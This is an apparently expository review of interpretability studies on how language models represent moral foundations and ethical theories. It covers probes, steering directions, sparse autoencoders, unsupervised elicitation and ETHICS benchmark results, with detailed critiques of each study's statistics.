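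To combine the scores, Yuan and colleagues assumed that each dilemma has a hidden verdict under each theory, acceptable or unacceptable, and that each model's scores vary around one average for acceptable behaviour and another for unacceptable behaviour. An algorithm alternates between estimating the verdicts and estimating each model's averages and spread until the estimates stabilise. Models whose scores separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour well have more influence on the estimated verdicts.

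For example, the small Claude model averaged 0.57 for acceptable behaviour and 0.37 for unacceptable behaviour. Given the spread of its scores, a score of 0.6 is about 4.3 times as likely for an acceptable case as for an unacceptable one. Llama 2 13B, an older model from Meta, separated the cases less well, so the same score from it is only about 2.3 times as likely for an acceptable case. If these were the only two models, their combined odds would be 4.3 × 2.3, or about 10 to 1, which is a probability of 0.91 that the behaviour is acceptable. Multiplying the odds assumes that the models make their errors independently. Models trained on similar text probably share many errors, so the consensus is likely to look more certain than it should.

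Llama 2 13B agreed least with the consensus on deontology and utilitarianism. Its tokeniser splits "deontology" into "de", "ont" and "ology". Yuan and colleagues made new copies of these tokens and trained their embeddings, along with a small added output layer, while keeping the rest of the model fixed. The loss combined the distance between the model's judgements and the consensus with a penalty for changing the direction of the embeddings, to keep them close to the original meaning. They did the same for "utilitarianism", then had the model judge the dilemmas again using the new tokens.

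The table gives the agreement between the tuned model and the consensus as an F1 score, before and after tuning.

| Models in the consensus | Model tuned | Deontology | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models from three companies | Llama 2 13B | 37.7 → 59.0 | 41.6 → 49.8 |
| The same four, with borderline scores counted as acceptable | Llama 2 13B | 56.6 → 68.1 | 65.6 → 68.5 |
| Five models, with Moonshot added | Llama 2 13B | 38.8 → 44.9 | 40.8 → 46.7 |
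| Four Llama models | Llama 2 7B | 39.8 → 37.9 | 43.1 → 39.1 |

Changing three token embeddings raised F1 for deontology by 21 points, but much of this gain may come from how F1 treats neutral answers. A score of exactly 0.5 normally counts as unacceptable. Counting it as acceptable raised the untuned model's F1 for deontology by 19 points, almost as much as the tuning did. After tuning, the model's average score rose from 0.53 to 0.55 for acceptable behaviour and from 0.40 to 0.42 for unacceptable behaviour. These averages cover all five categories, only two of which were tuned, but they suggest that the model became slightly more lenient and not much better at distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Tuning still raised F1 for deontology by 11.5 points when a score of 0.5 counted as acceptable.

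The models in the Llama-only group agreed poorly with one another, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that the group's results declined because the consensus contained no clear pattern to learn. The method can therefore fail when the models have no shared view, which is better than producing an apparent improvement whether or not they agree.

The models separated some theories more than others. In their consensus judgements across the dilemmas, the scores for justice and virtue had a correlation of about 0.83, while deontology and utilitarianism had the weakest correlation of any pair, about 0.55. Yuan and colleagues connect this weak correlation with the familiar conflict between the two theories. The models seem to have applied different standards, though the prompt had given them those standards. Some of the difference may also be noise, since the models disagreed with one another a good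 deal on deontology, and noisy scores correlate less strongly.

Yuan and colleagues say that they aim for coherence among models and don't claim that the consensus is correct. They compared the consensus with human judgements of 400 dilemmas. It matched people's verdicts in 56% of cases for deontology and 61% for utilitarianism, and in 68% and 78% of the cases that people found clearest. The annotators were not philosophers and had only a short description of each theory, so their answers are an imperfect standard. Still, 56% is not much better than chance, so moving a model closer to the consensus on deontology does not necessarily make its judgements more consistent with the theory.

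## Whether pretraining alone separates moral foundations

The theory scores that Aijaz and colleagues added to their classifier came from DeepSeek, which had learned from text. If a language model can score a case for deontology, it presumably already has some of the structure that the scores were supposed to add. The best place to look for such structure is a base model, which has only learned to predict the next word. Developers train base models further, on example answers and people's preferences, to produce instruction-tuned models that answer users' questions. If an instruction-tuned model distinguishes care from loyalty, that extra training might be the reason, whereas a base model could only have learned the distinction from text.

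### Directions from vignettes, tested on Reddit posts

Yu and colleagues compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The models come from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues started with a published set of one-sentence vignettes, such as one about a girl who laughs when another student forgets her lines in a school play. GPT-5 mini wrote more in the same style until each foundation had a little over 200, and experts checked them. Another set described breaches of social convention. At every layer, Yu and colleagues found a direction for each foundation by subtracting the average hidden state for the convention vignettes from the average for that foundation's vignettes.

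Two averages almost always differ, so finding five directions is not evidence of moral structure. Vignettes about five sports would also have produced five directions. Yu and colleagues therefore tested whether the directions could separate texts that were not used to compute them. They took Reddit posts that people had confidently labelled with a single foundation, scored each post by its dot product with that foundation's direction, and compared these scores with those of non-moral posts.

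A standardised Wasserstein distance measures the separation. It is the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's, divided by the spread within the groups. A value of 0.5 means an average shift of half a standard deviation.

Across the 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the distances ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority had the highest median, 0.39, and loyalty the lowest, 0.24. If the scores formed two bell curves of equal width, about 90% of their area would overlap at a distance of 0.24. A random loyalty post scored higher than a random non-moral post about 56% of the time, and a random authority post did so 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

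These separations are small, and they would probably be smaller on new posts because of how the layers were chosen. For each model and foundation, Yu and colleagues reported the layer that best separated these same posts, and they considered only layers where the foundation's posts scored higher. So it means little that the foundation's posts scored higher in all 35 results. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, they scored lower in 33% of layers on average. The larger distances, such as 0.71 for purity in Qwen2.5-7B, are hard to attribute to this selection, but a distance of 0.16 might be much smaller at a layer chosen in advance.

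The comparison with non-moral posts also cannot show that a model separates the foundations, since a post about care could score highly along the care direction just because it is about morality. Testing for separation required comparing the foundations with one another, and those results were much more uneven.

Instruction tuning had no consistent effect. At the layer where the base model did best, the distance for care rose by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and the distance for purity rose by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five distances fell by 0.09 to 0.34. Some decline was likely because the layer was chosen for the base model and may not suit the tuned one. Yu and colleagues conclude that later training rearranges moral structure that pretraining has already created. Their base-model results support the part about pretraining, at least for the distinction between moral and non-moral posts.

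### What the directions contain and what they do

A single direction may combine several narrower ones. To separate them, Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few components, called features, from a very large set. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses 64 of about 131,000 features at a time. For each foundation, the researchers picked the ten features at each sampled layer whose directions were closest to the foundation's. They collected the web texts that activated each feature most strongly, and GPT-5.1 described what those texts had in common. Human reviewers checked the features that GPT-5.1 had assigned to a foundation and corrected about 8% of them.

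In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some features divide a foundation sensibly, with one care feature responding to physical suffering and another to emotional distress. More oddly, one "fairness" feature responds to the quality of evidence in research studies, one "authority" feature to job titles such as "assistant professor", and one "purity" feature to health and immunity. No feature received a confident loyalty label, which Yu and colleagues attribute to their small sample of texts. The directions apparently mix moral concerns with the subjects people often discuss alongside them.

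Yu and colleagues then added the directions to the models' hidden states while the models answered a standard questionnaire about moral foundations. They scored each answer as the average of the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose roughly in proportion to the amount added and fell when they subtracted the direction.

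The largest addition was a fifth of the hidden state's usual length. Based on the slopes reported for Llama-3.1-8B, an addition of this size would move a score by about 0.08 points on the five-point scale in the base version and 0.28 in the instruction-tuned version. Steering did little damage to the models' other abilities, lowering accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models checked. Adding the ten selected features had a stronger effect than adding the whole direction in 17 of 20 cases.

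They also steered the models along a direction from authority to care and gave them a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values. The answers moved as moral psychology predicts in 76% of 84 comparisons, though the comparisons overlap because some scores combine others. Answers to a question about political views moved as predicted in only 4 of 14 models. The directions clearly affect answers, but this doesn't show that they act through the concepts they are named after.

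### Six probes with something in common

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson probed three base models from the Allen Institute for AI: two sizes of OLMo-2, with roughly 1 and 7 billion parameters, and OLMoE, which uses only part of its network for each token. The study used 240 pairs of sentences, 40 for each of six moral foundations, including liberty. Each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. At every layer, Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each foundation to distinguish the moral sentences from their neutral partners.

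All six probes reached 100% accuracy at some layer of the smaller OLMo-2, and none fell below 87.5% at any layer. Each test set had only 16 sentences, so a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%. The probes were already at least 93.8% accurate at the first layer, where the model has had little chance to combine information from different words, so vocabulary may explain much of their success.

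To test whether the model distinguishes foundations such as care and fairness from each other, which the individual probes did not require, Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions formed by the probes' weights. If all six directions were the same, the model would represent morality in general but not separate foundations, while right angles between them would mean the foundations had nothing in common. The average cosine between two foundations was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. For six non-moral concepts, including tense, sentiment and grammaticality, it was 0.013, almost exactly a right angle. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the foundations are distinct but share a component.

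The comparison shows that six probes trained this way don't necessarily share a direction, but it doesn't show that the component shared by the foundation probes is moral. The six foundations are related by design, while tense and sentiment have little to do with each other. Probes for six emotions would have been a fairer comparison, and they might also share a component. Moral sentences also tend to be more emotional than neutral ones, so the shared component could reflect emotion, which the paper acknowledges it doesn't rule out.

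The evidence from training is stronger. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis on 37 saved copies of the smaller OLMo-2 from early in its pretraining.

| Training step | Average cosine between foundations | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

The sentences, labels and probes stayed the same while the model trained. Before training, the probes did no better than chance, so neither the labels nor the probes can account for the later accuracy. The model must have learned from text whatever the probes detect. The cosine peaked around step 5,000 and then declined slowly, which suggests that the model first learned what moral sentences have in common and then separated the foundations further.

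It is less clear that these directions correspond to particular foundations. Reblitz-Richardson computed a second set of directions by subtracting averages, using 30 of the published vignettes that Yu and colleagues had started from. In the larger OLMo-2, the cosine between the two datasets' directions for the same foundation was between 0.07 and 0.21. Within the original dataset, the same method gave an average cosine of 0.41 between different foundations. Directions for the same foundation were therefore less similar across datasets than directions for different foundations typically were within one dataset, although these figures come from different layers. With only five vignettes per foundation, some of the mismatch must be noise. But a general moral component could also have produced the small positive cosines.

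### Dilemmas

Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on 300 dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more agony, which sets care against authority. Each dilemma had a neutral counterpart, and the probe for each pair gave a direction for dilemmas between those two foundations.

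If a dilemma were simply the sum of its two foundations, its direction would lie entirely in the plane defined by their directions. In the smaller OLMo-2, using the most favourable layer for each dilemma, this plane accounted for 11.8% of the squared length of the dilemma direction on average, compared with 4.4% for planes defined by two unrelated foundations. Averaged over all layers, the figures were 9.1% and 3.9%. The two foundations usually contributed about equally. Dilemmas that shared a foundation had more similar directions (0.273) than those that didn't (0.196).

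The direction for a dilemma therefore contains some information about the foundations involved. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the large remainder represents the conflict between those foundations, but much of it may reflect narrative style. The dilemmas are short narratives, whereas the single-foundation sentences are plain statements. The dilemma directions at first formed a separate cluster from the foundation directions, but the separation disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson looked only at the part of each direction in the space spanned by the six foundations. Stories in which care and authority recommend the same act would help separate the two explanations, because if their directions had the same remainder, it couldn't represent conflict.

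### Whether the foundations form the predicted groups

Moral Foundations Theory divides the foundations into those that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) and those that hold groups together (loyalty, authority and purity). Neither study found this division.

Reblitz-Richardson tested the predicted grouping by comparing the average cosine within the groups with the average between them. Six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways, and the p-value is the share of these divisions that fit at least as well as the predicted one. Even if the predicted division fitted best, p would be 1/10, so the test could never reach the usual threshold of 0.05. In the smaller OLMo-2, p was between 0.40 and 0.80, so three or more other divisions always fitted at least as well. The result doesn't support the predicted groups, but it can't exclude a weak tendency towards them.

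Yu and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of their five foundations. Loyalty and authority were barely separated in any of the 14 models, with distances from 0.06 to 0.27. In 12 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although the theory groups it with care. Purity was well separated from the other foundations in 12 models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, purity's distance from authority was 0.82, compared with 0.07 for loyalty. Roughly, care is on one side, purity is on the other, and fairness, loyalty and authority are together in the middle.

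Some of this pattern also appears in OLMo-2. Loyalty and authority were the most similar pair at two of the three layers for which Reblitz-Richardson gives every cosine. Fairness was closer to authority than to care at all three. Park and colleagues also found earlier, in a much smaller encoder, that the words for betrayal and subversion were closer together than those for any other two labels. The studies' results differ on purity, which often clustered with care in OLMo-2.

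Yu and colleagues attribute the closeness of fairness, loyalty and authority to pretraining and later training, which they think jointly reward compliance. Later training might explain why the three are especially close in some instruction-tuned models, but loyalty and authority were also close in the base models, so pretraining must be part of the cause. The reason may just be that people often write about loyalty and authority together, as when they discuss armies, families and political parties.

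These results weaken Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the models support pluralist accounts of morality over theories that reduce all moral judgement to harm. They base that conclusion on the models separating morality into several "irreducible" dimensions. The distance between care and purity does count against a single dimension. But two foundations with a distance of only 0.06 between them are hardly irreducible, so the results support about three moral regions better than five. The missing groups are not evidence against moral structure in the models because, as Yu and colleagues point out, surveys of people in different cultures don't consistently produce the two groups either.

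### Moral judgements without labels

Vignettes and probes both rely on people to label which texts are about care. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei tested whether base models could sort moral judgements without labelled examples in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They used Internal Coherence Maximization, a method that Wen, Ankner and colleagues had developed for other tasks in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025).

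The method looks for a set of true-or-false labels that the model finds coherent. Each possible set of labels has a score:

U = αP − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives the labels. I is the number of contradictions, and α sets the balance between P and I.

Suppose there are four claims, including "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". If the labels follow ordinary ideas of good behaviour, the model might give each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, so P is 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. If the labels are random and each has a probability of 0.5, P is −2.77. Labelling every claim "true" is useless but also easy to predict. At a probability of 0.95 per label, P is −0.21, the best of the three. The score therefore includes a penalty, I, for contradictions. If two of the claims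 contradict each other, I is 1, and with α = 1 the score for labelling everything "true" drops to −1.21.

Trying every combination of labels is impossible for a large dataset. The search therefore starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score. Early on, it also accepts some changes that lower the score, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels.

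Alizadeh and colleagues applied this method to four base models, using 2,024 everyday judgements from the Commonsense Norm Bank. The resulting labels matched people's judgements at least 81% of the time for every model. When asked directly, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was barely better than chance, and the 70B version scored about 75%. They also used 1,024 examples from each of four parts of ETHICS. The table shows the base models' accuracy when asked directly and with the coherence method.

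| Part of ETHICS | Model | Asked directly | Coherence method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense morality | Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 86% |
| Common-sense morality | Mistral-7B | 67% | 96% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama-3.1-8B | about 58% | 80% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama-3.1-70B | below 80% | 94% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral-7B | 49% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 82% |

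After further training on the method's labels, the base models did about as well on most tasks as chat models trained on human labels.

Alizadeh and colleagues explain the low scores for utilitarianism by the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people, but their example of the task requires little such weighing. The model has to decide whether an afternoon of hide-and-seek was more pleasant if a younger brother giggled whenever he was caught or if the game tired him out enough for a nap. The difference is small, and people might disagree about it. The low scores may be due more to such fine comparisons than to weak consequentialist reasoning.

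Their test of social bias is also hard to interpret. It used 8,094 statements that a particular group has, or should have, a particular human right, and a model failed whenever it did not affirm the right. The failure rate was 12.0% for base models, 9.9% for chat models and 4.1% with the coherence method. But a model that labelled every statement "true" would never fail, and the coherence method has a built-in tendency to label statements uniformly. The improvement might therefore have little to do with moral judgement.

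The results on Norm Bank and ETHICS are better evidence that base models have learned which acts people approve of. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes such methods as semi-supervised over the whole training process, because they succeed when pretraining has already given the model a good approximation to the answers. Here, the pretraining text probably included many explicit moral verdicts. The longer common-sense cases in ETHICS come from a Reddit forum where users judge one another's behaviour, and the models may have seen some of those posts. Learning from explicit verdicts is less surprising than working out moral distinctions from text that never states them.

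The method also works only for concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one mentioning the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connected the sun with quality. Approval is evidently prominent enough, which fits the earlier finding that a direction from "do" to "don't" stands out in sentence embeddings. Alizadeh and colleagues didn't have the models sort texts by foundation, so their results don't show whether the difference between care and loyalty is equally prominent.

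An unsupervised method can also pick up a prominent concept instead of the intended one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several related methods, including a substitute for the coherence search that needs less compute. When the task was to label political statements for factual accuracy, most of the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods were also about as confident about contested political values as about solutions to maths problems. If the coherence method behaves the same way, it could give confident verdicts on moral questions that divide people, and so represent pluralism poorly.

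### Why clusters and probes disagree

Park and colleagues found that an embedding space with no training beyond pretraining did not divide neatly into moral foundations. In OLMo-2, however, probes identify each foundation's sentences almost perfectly. These findings can both be true because a probe can detect a small difference that clustering misses.

Suppose each text is represented by two numbers, the first for its topic and the second for its moral value. Texts A (10, 1) and B (10, −1) share a topic but have opposite moral values. Text C (−10, 1) has a different topic but the same moral value as A. The dot product of A and B is 100 − 1 = 99 and their lengths multiply to 101, so their cosine is 0.98. The cosine of A and C is −0.98. A clustering algorithm would put A with B and leave C on its own, which is wrong if the goal is to group texts by moral value. But a probe that gives the first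 number zero weight would still separate the texts by moral value without error.

Reblitz-Richardson found both results in one model, the larger OLMo-2. Probes detected the foundations easily, but clustering the model's hidden states for the moral sentences produced groups that barely matched the foundations. The best layer scored 0.032 on a scale where 0 is a chance-level match and 1 is a perfect one.

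Probes do use moral labels, and so did Yu and colleagues when they computed their directions. But the labels only help to find a direction and don't change the hidden states. If we add a fourth text, D, at (−10, −1), and group A with C and B with D by their moral labels, the group averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Subtracting them gives (0, 2), which is exactly the moral direction, because the topics are balanced and cancel out. With only A in one group and D in the other, the difference would be (20, 2), which is mostly about topic. Each of Reblitz-Richardson's moral sentences had a neutral partner on the same topic, which kept the topics balanced.

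Contrastive training with moral labels changes the space. If it shrank the first number from 10 to 0.1 in this example, A and B would have a cosine of −0.98 and A and C a cosine of 0.98, so clustering would then group the texts by moral value. Park and colleagues' labelled training did roughly this, though the information it used may largely have been in the space already.

This difference doesn't fully explain their results, however. A linear probe also did much better on their embeddings after the labelled training. If the untouched embeddings had contained all the information in an equally accessible form, the gain should have been much smaller. Their encoder was much smaller than the models that Yu and colleagues studied, and their task was harder than Reblitz-Richardson's, since it required assigning ten moral labels to real tweets instead of telling a moral sentence from its neutral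 partner. On real Reddit posts, the directions in the larger models also separated the foundations far less cleanly than the probes separated Reblitz-Richardson's generated sentences.

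## Whether hidden states separate ethical theories

A probe can distinguish care from loyalty by detecting what a text is about. Ethical theories are harder to separate this way, because a consequentialist and a deontologist may discuss the same promise and the same harm and disagree only about which one determines what is right. To find theories in hidden states, researchers need examples that vary the theory but keep the subject the same. Several have used the ETHICS dataset, but its five parts differ in much more than theory.

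### Probes for the five parts of ETHICS

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained a separate linear probe for each part of the benchmark in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They turned every example into a question with two possible answers, A and B, and trained the probe to predict the benchmark's label from the hidden state at the last token. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes reached about 95% accuracy for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism. Probes on the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, scored between 80% and 90% even though it was a base model, so the probes' accuracy can't depend entirely on instruction tuning.

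Xu and colleagues then tested each probe on the other four parts. They reasoned that if a model stored only a single scale from good to bad, every probe would learn that scale and do about equally well on every part. But the results were uneven. A probe trained on deontology scored 67% on virtue, while one trained on common-sense morality scored 51% on justice, close to guessing. They concluded that the models represent the five frameworks differently but with many shared features.

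The probes were also very confident when they were wrong. On unfamiliar parts, the gap between a probe's average confidence and its accuracy exceeded 0.4 in some cases. For comparison, a probe that is 90% confident on average and right half the time has a gap of 0.4. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that examples from different frameworks share features that trigger confident predictions. But a linear classifier is confident about any point far from its boundary, whether or not the point resembles its training data. They acknowledge that the result doesn't directly measure the model's own uncertainty.

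### What the parts of ETHICS ask

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark, which has over 130,000 examples, most written by crowd workers. Each part has its own kind of task, and Xu and colleagues also gave each part its own question.

| Part | What the benchmark tests | Question in the probing study |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a duty attached to a role, is reasonable | Should this scenario occur? |
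| Utilitarianism | Which of two events is more pleasant for the person involved | Which is preferable? |
| Virtue | Whether a character trait fits someone's behaviour | Does this behaviour reflect this trait? |
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | Is this scenario just? |
| Common-sense morality | Whether the narrator did something clearly wrong | Is this morally acceptable? |

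None of these tasks requires an ethical theory. One utilitarian example compares biting into an apple with biting into a laundry pod, when both turn out to be sour. Kantians and utilitarians would agree on which is more pleasant. The task also leaves out adding up the effects on everyone concerned, the step that makes utilitarianism distinctive. *JETHICS* (2025), which describes a Japanese counterpart of the benchmark, acknowledges that its utilitarian part tests whether a model can judge human well-being and that its common-sense part refers to no particular theory.

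Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test knowledge of the factors that each theory emphasises, and the tasks suit that aim. They also wanted clear-cut answers, so they excluded moral dilemmas and discarded examples on which people disagreed. These exclusions make the benchmark cleaner but remove many of the cases in which a deontologist and a utilitarian would reach different verdicts.

Uneven transfer could come from the tasks themselves, so it doesn't rule out a model with only a single moral scale from good to bad. In an example from the virtue part, Eric sees a man running towards the lift and presses the button to close the door. The correct answer is yes for the trait "rude" and no for "polite". A probe that had learned only to detect bad behaviour would give the same answer for both traits and get one wrong. The same probe might do well on common-sense morality, where the label depends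 on whether the act was wrong.

The proportions of the labels also complicate the comparison between the two probes. Each virtue scenario comes with five traits, only one of which fits, so always answering "no" gives 80% accuracy. If Xu and colleagues kept those proportions, the virtue probe removed three-quarters of the errors, cutting the error rate from 20% to 5%. The utilitarian probe, whose labels they had balanced, removed about two-thirds, cutting the rate from 50% to 16%. The two tasks would then be much closer in difficulty than 95% and 84% suggest, and a score of 67% on virtue would be worse than always answering "no". *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) reports a similar imbalance in its own samples from ETHICS. In the virtue sample, 88.3% of the examples had the same correct answer, and in the utilitarian sample all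 of them did.

### Disagreement between two probes

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers are less stable when its deontology and utilitarianism probes disagree. Let p_d and p_u be the two probes' probabilities of a positive label. Each probe's confidence is c = 2|p − 0.5|, which is 0 at even odds and 1 at certainty. The conflict score is

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

The score C is high only when both probes are confident and they disagree. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.10, they differ by 0.85 and the lower confidence is 0.8, so C is 0.68. If they are 0.95 and 0.45, they differ by 0.5 but the lower confidence is only 0.1, so C is 0.05.

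The researchers sampled examples with conflict scores in the top and bottom quarters and had each model answer every example ten times, at a setting that makes its answers vary. They measured instability by the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if all ten agree and 1 if they split evenly. The correlation between entropy and conflict score was 0.36 for Mistral-7B, 0.29 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B, so conflict accounted for 8% to 13% of the variation in instability. The correlations across all examples would probably be weaker, because leaving out the middle half tends to inflate them.

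It is unclear what moral conflict the score measures. The utilitarian probe learned whether the more pleasant event was in position A or B. Suppose both probes give a probability of 0.9 for a pair of events, so C is 0. If the two events are swapped, an accurate utilitarian probe should give about 0.1. If the deontology probe still gives 0.9, C rises to 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, although nothing morally important has changed. When the example is an excuse for not walking a dog, the utilitarian probe has no pair of events to compare.

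### The later checks

After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues rephrased test examples without changing their meaning and found only a low correlation between a probe's predictions for the original and new wordings. They concluded that the probes rely partly on surface features of the benchmark's templates, and they reported these results among the paper's limitations.

They also added the probes' directions to the models' hidden states. This changed how often a model preferred A to B but didn't make its ethical judgements more accurate. One would expect this result if the probes had learned something about the answer format. Finally, they had not controlled for difficulty. Their preliminary analysis suggests that complex or ambiguous examples may both make the probes disagree and make the answers unstable.

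The transfer patterns and the development across layers describe what the probes do without assuming that the directions cause anything, so Xu and colleagues maintain that these findings still hold after these checks. In all six models, for example, transfer between parts was best about 65% of the way through the layers and then declined. But if a probe's output depends on wording, a pattern among the five probes may only reflect differences between five styles of writing. Finding it in six models doesn't remove that doubt, because all six were given the same templates.

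Huang and colleagues avoided the benchmark's labels by probing the models' own reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reasoned about each case in four steps. For each step, a third model divided 100 points among Kantian deontology, act utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two theories based on agreements between people. A linear probe then predicted this division from the hidden state at the end of the step.

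The probe's error was 22.2% lower for Llama and 16.8% lower for Qwen than the error of a baseline whose only input was which of the four steps it was given. That is a modest gain. A step that contains "duty" will probably receive more points for deontology, so the probe could have beaten the baseline, which had no access to the text, by detecting such words.

The labels are also uncertain. The average cosine between people's divisions of the points and the scoring model's was 0.859, but this is weak evidence of agreement because lists without negative numbers tend to have high cosines with each other. For example, an uninformative split of 20 points each has a cosine of 0.82 with a division into 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0.

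### Questions about rules and questions about outcomes

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) varied the framing of a question independently of the judgement it called for. Some questions appealed to a rule, as in "Given the social rule that you should be careful around animals you don't know". Others asked the model to consider "the outcomes and effects on those involved". Within each framing, the action was acceptable in half of the examples and unacceptable in the rest, so the 720 training examples contained 180 of each combination.

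Shi trained one probe to identify the framing and another to identify the judgement, in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Positions along the framing probe's direction correlated with the framing at 0.88 to 0.98 and with the judgement at 0.03 at most. The judgement probe's direction showed the reverse pattern. This counts against the idea that the models have a single scale of strictness, on which a question about rules is just a stricter question.

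But some of this independence comes from the design. Framing and judgement are uncorrelated in the training examples, so the squares of a direction's correlations with framing and judgement can't add up to more than 1. In Mistral-7B, the framing direction's correlation with framing was 0.978, so its correlation with judgement could not have exceeded 0.21. The limit for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.44, so the observed 0.03 is more informative. But a model that distinguished polite questions from blunt ones might also have two nearly independent directions if the training examples crossed politeness with acceptability in the same way.

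Both probes scored 100% on 240 held-out examples from the same sources. Shi compared the framing probe with three lexical baselines, which use only the words in the text, to find out how much of this accuracy came from vocabulary. Two were trained on word counts, one with single words and the other with pairs of adjacent words as well. The third checked for framing words from a hand-picked list. Shi then wrote 32 new questions with different phrasings, half about moral matters and half about legal ones.

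| Classifier | Held-out examples | New phrasings | Correct out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 100% | 59.4% | 19 |
| Single-word counts | 100% | 50.0% | 16 |
| Word-pair counts | 100% | 43.8% | 14 |
| Hand-chosen keywords | 87.9% | 75.0% | 24 |

The perfect scores on the held-out examples are weak evidence of moral representation, since counting words was enough to match them. On the new phrasings, the probe was not significantly better than chance. Tossing a coin for each question would give 19 or more correct answers about 19% of the time. The same accuracy on about 130 questions would have been significant at the usual threshold.

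Shi reports that the probe beat the strongest word-count baseline by 15.6 percentage points, but that figure is the probe's lead over the word-pair version. The single-word version did better than the word-pair version on the new phrasings, and the probe beat it by only three questions. The keyword detector's lead over the probe is also uncertain. If the detector avoided five of the probe's errors and made no new ones, the two-sided p-value would be 0.06.

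Shi also left out each source of examples in turn during training and tested the probe on the missing one. Accuracy was 90% or more for three sources but 51.7% for the deontology part of ETHICS, where both framings open with the same words. This suggests the probe relies on distinctive openings. The labels for that source are also doubtful. One question labelled "consequence" is whether circumstances make an action acceptable "despite the general prohibition", which sounds at least as much like a question about rules.

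Shi claims only that the models are sensitive to framing, which fits the evidence well. A model that separates the two kinds of question has, in Shi's words, "distinguished two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory". Shi did not test whether a model applies commitments such as willing a rule for everyone or adding up welfare across people. With neutral questions, a model's position along the framing direction had almost no correlation (−0.06) with whether it then reasoned from rules or from consequences.

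Steering gave mixed results. Adding the framing direction to Qwen's hidden states changed its preference between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" about 2.3 times as much as adding a random direction. Shi also wrote ten pairs of questions with opposite correct answers. In one pair, a doctor with a single dose of a drug must choose between a child and a 70-year-old who was on the waiting list first. One question says the doctor must follow the first-come-first-served rule, and the other says treating the child would save about 60 more years of life.

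With steering, Qwen answered seven of the ten rule-framed questions correctly instead of four, and its score on the others stayed at eight. Three changes in the same direction are too few to rule out chance. What appears to be the same intervention at layer 10 also shifts acceptable rule-framed cases by +2.03 in one set of Shi's results and −1.08 in another. Removing the direction had almost no selective effect. A stricter check would be the competing-target test in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026), which compares the effects of vectors built for rival theories.

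### Words and settings that probes can pick up

Adding a word or two can change whether a model classifies a sentence as an obligation. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, took sentences from the common-sense part of ETHICS and added expressions such as "must", "ought to" and "have to". GPT-4o classified 2% of the original sentences as obligations and 98% of the altered ones. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figure rose from 1% to 86%. Negated forms such as "must not" had a similar effect.

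People responded to these words too, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (a clear obligation), the average human rating of the common-sense sentences rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90. Some rise is reasonable, since a speaker who says "must" is often stating an obligation. But "You should have an umbrella when it rains" is usually just advice, and the models mostly failed to distinguish advice from obligation.

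Park, Lee and Choi studied answers rather than hidden states, but if "must" has such a strong effect on a model's output, the model's hidden states have to carry some information about the word. A probe trained on sentences about duty could use that information to score well without detecting anything about duties. Shi's question about the waiting list has the same weakness, because only the rule-framed version contains "must".

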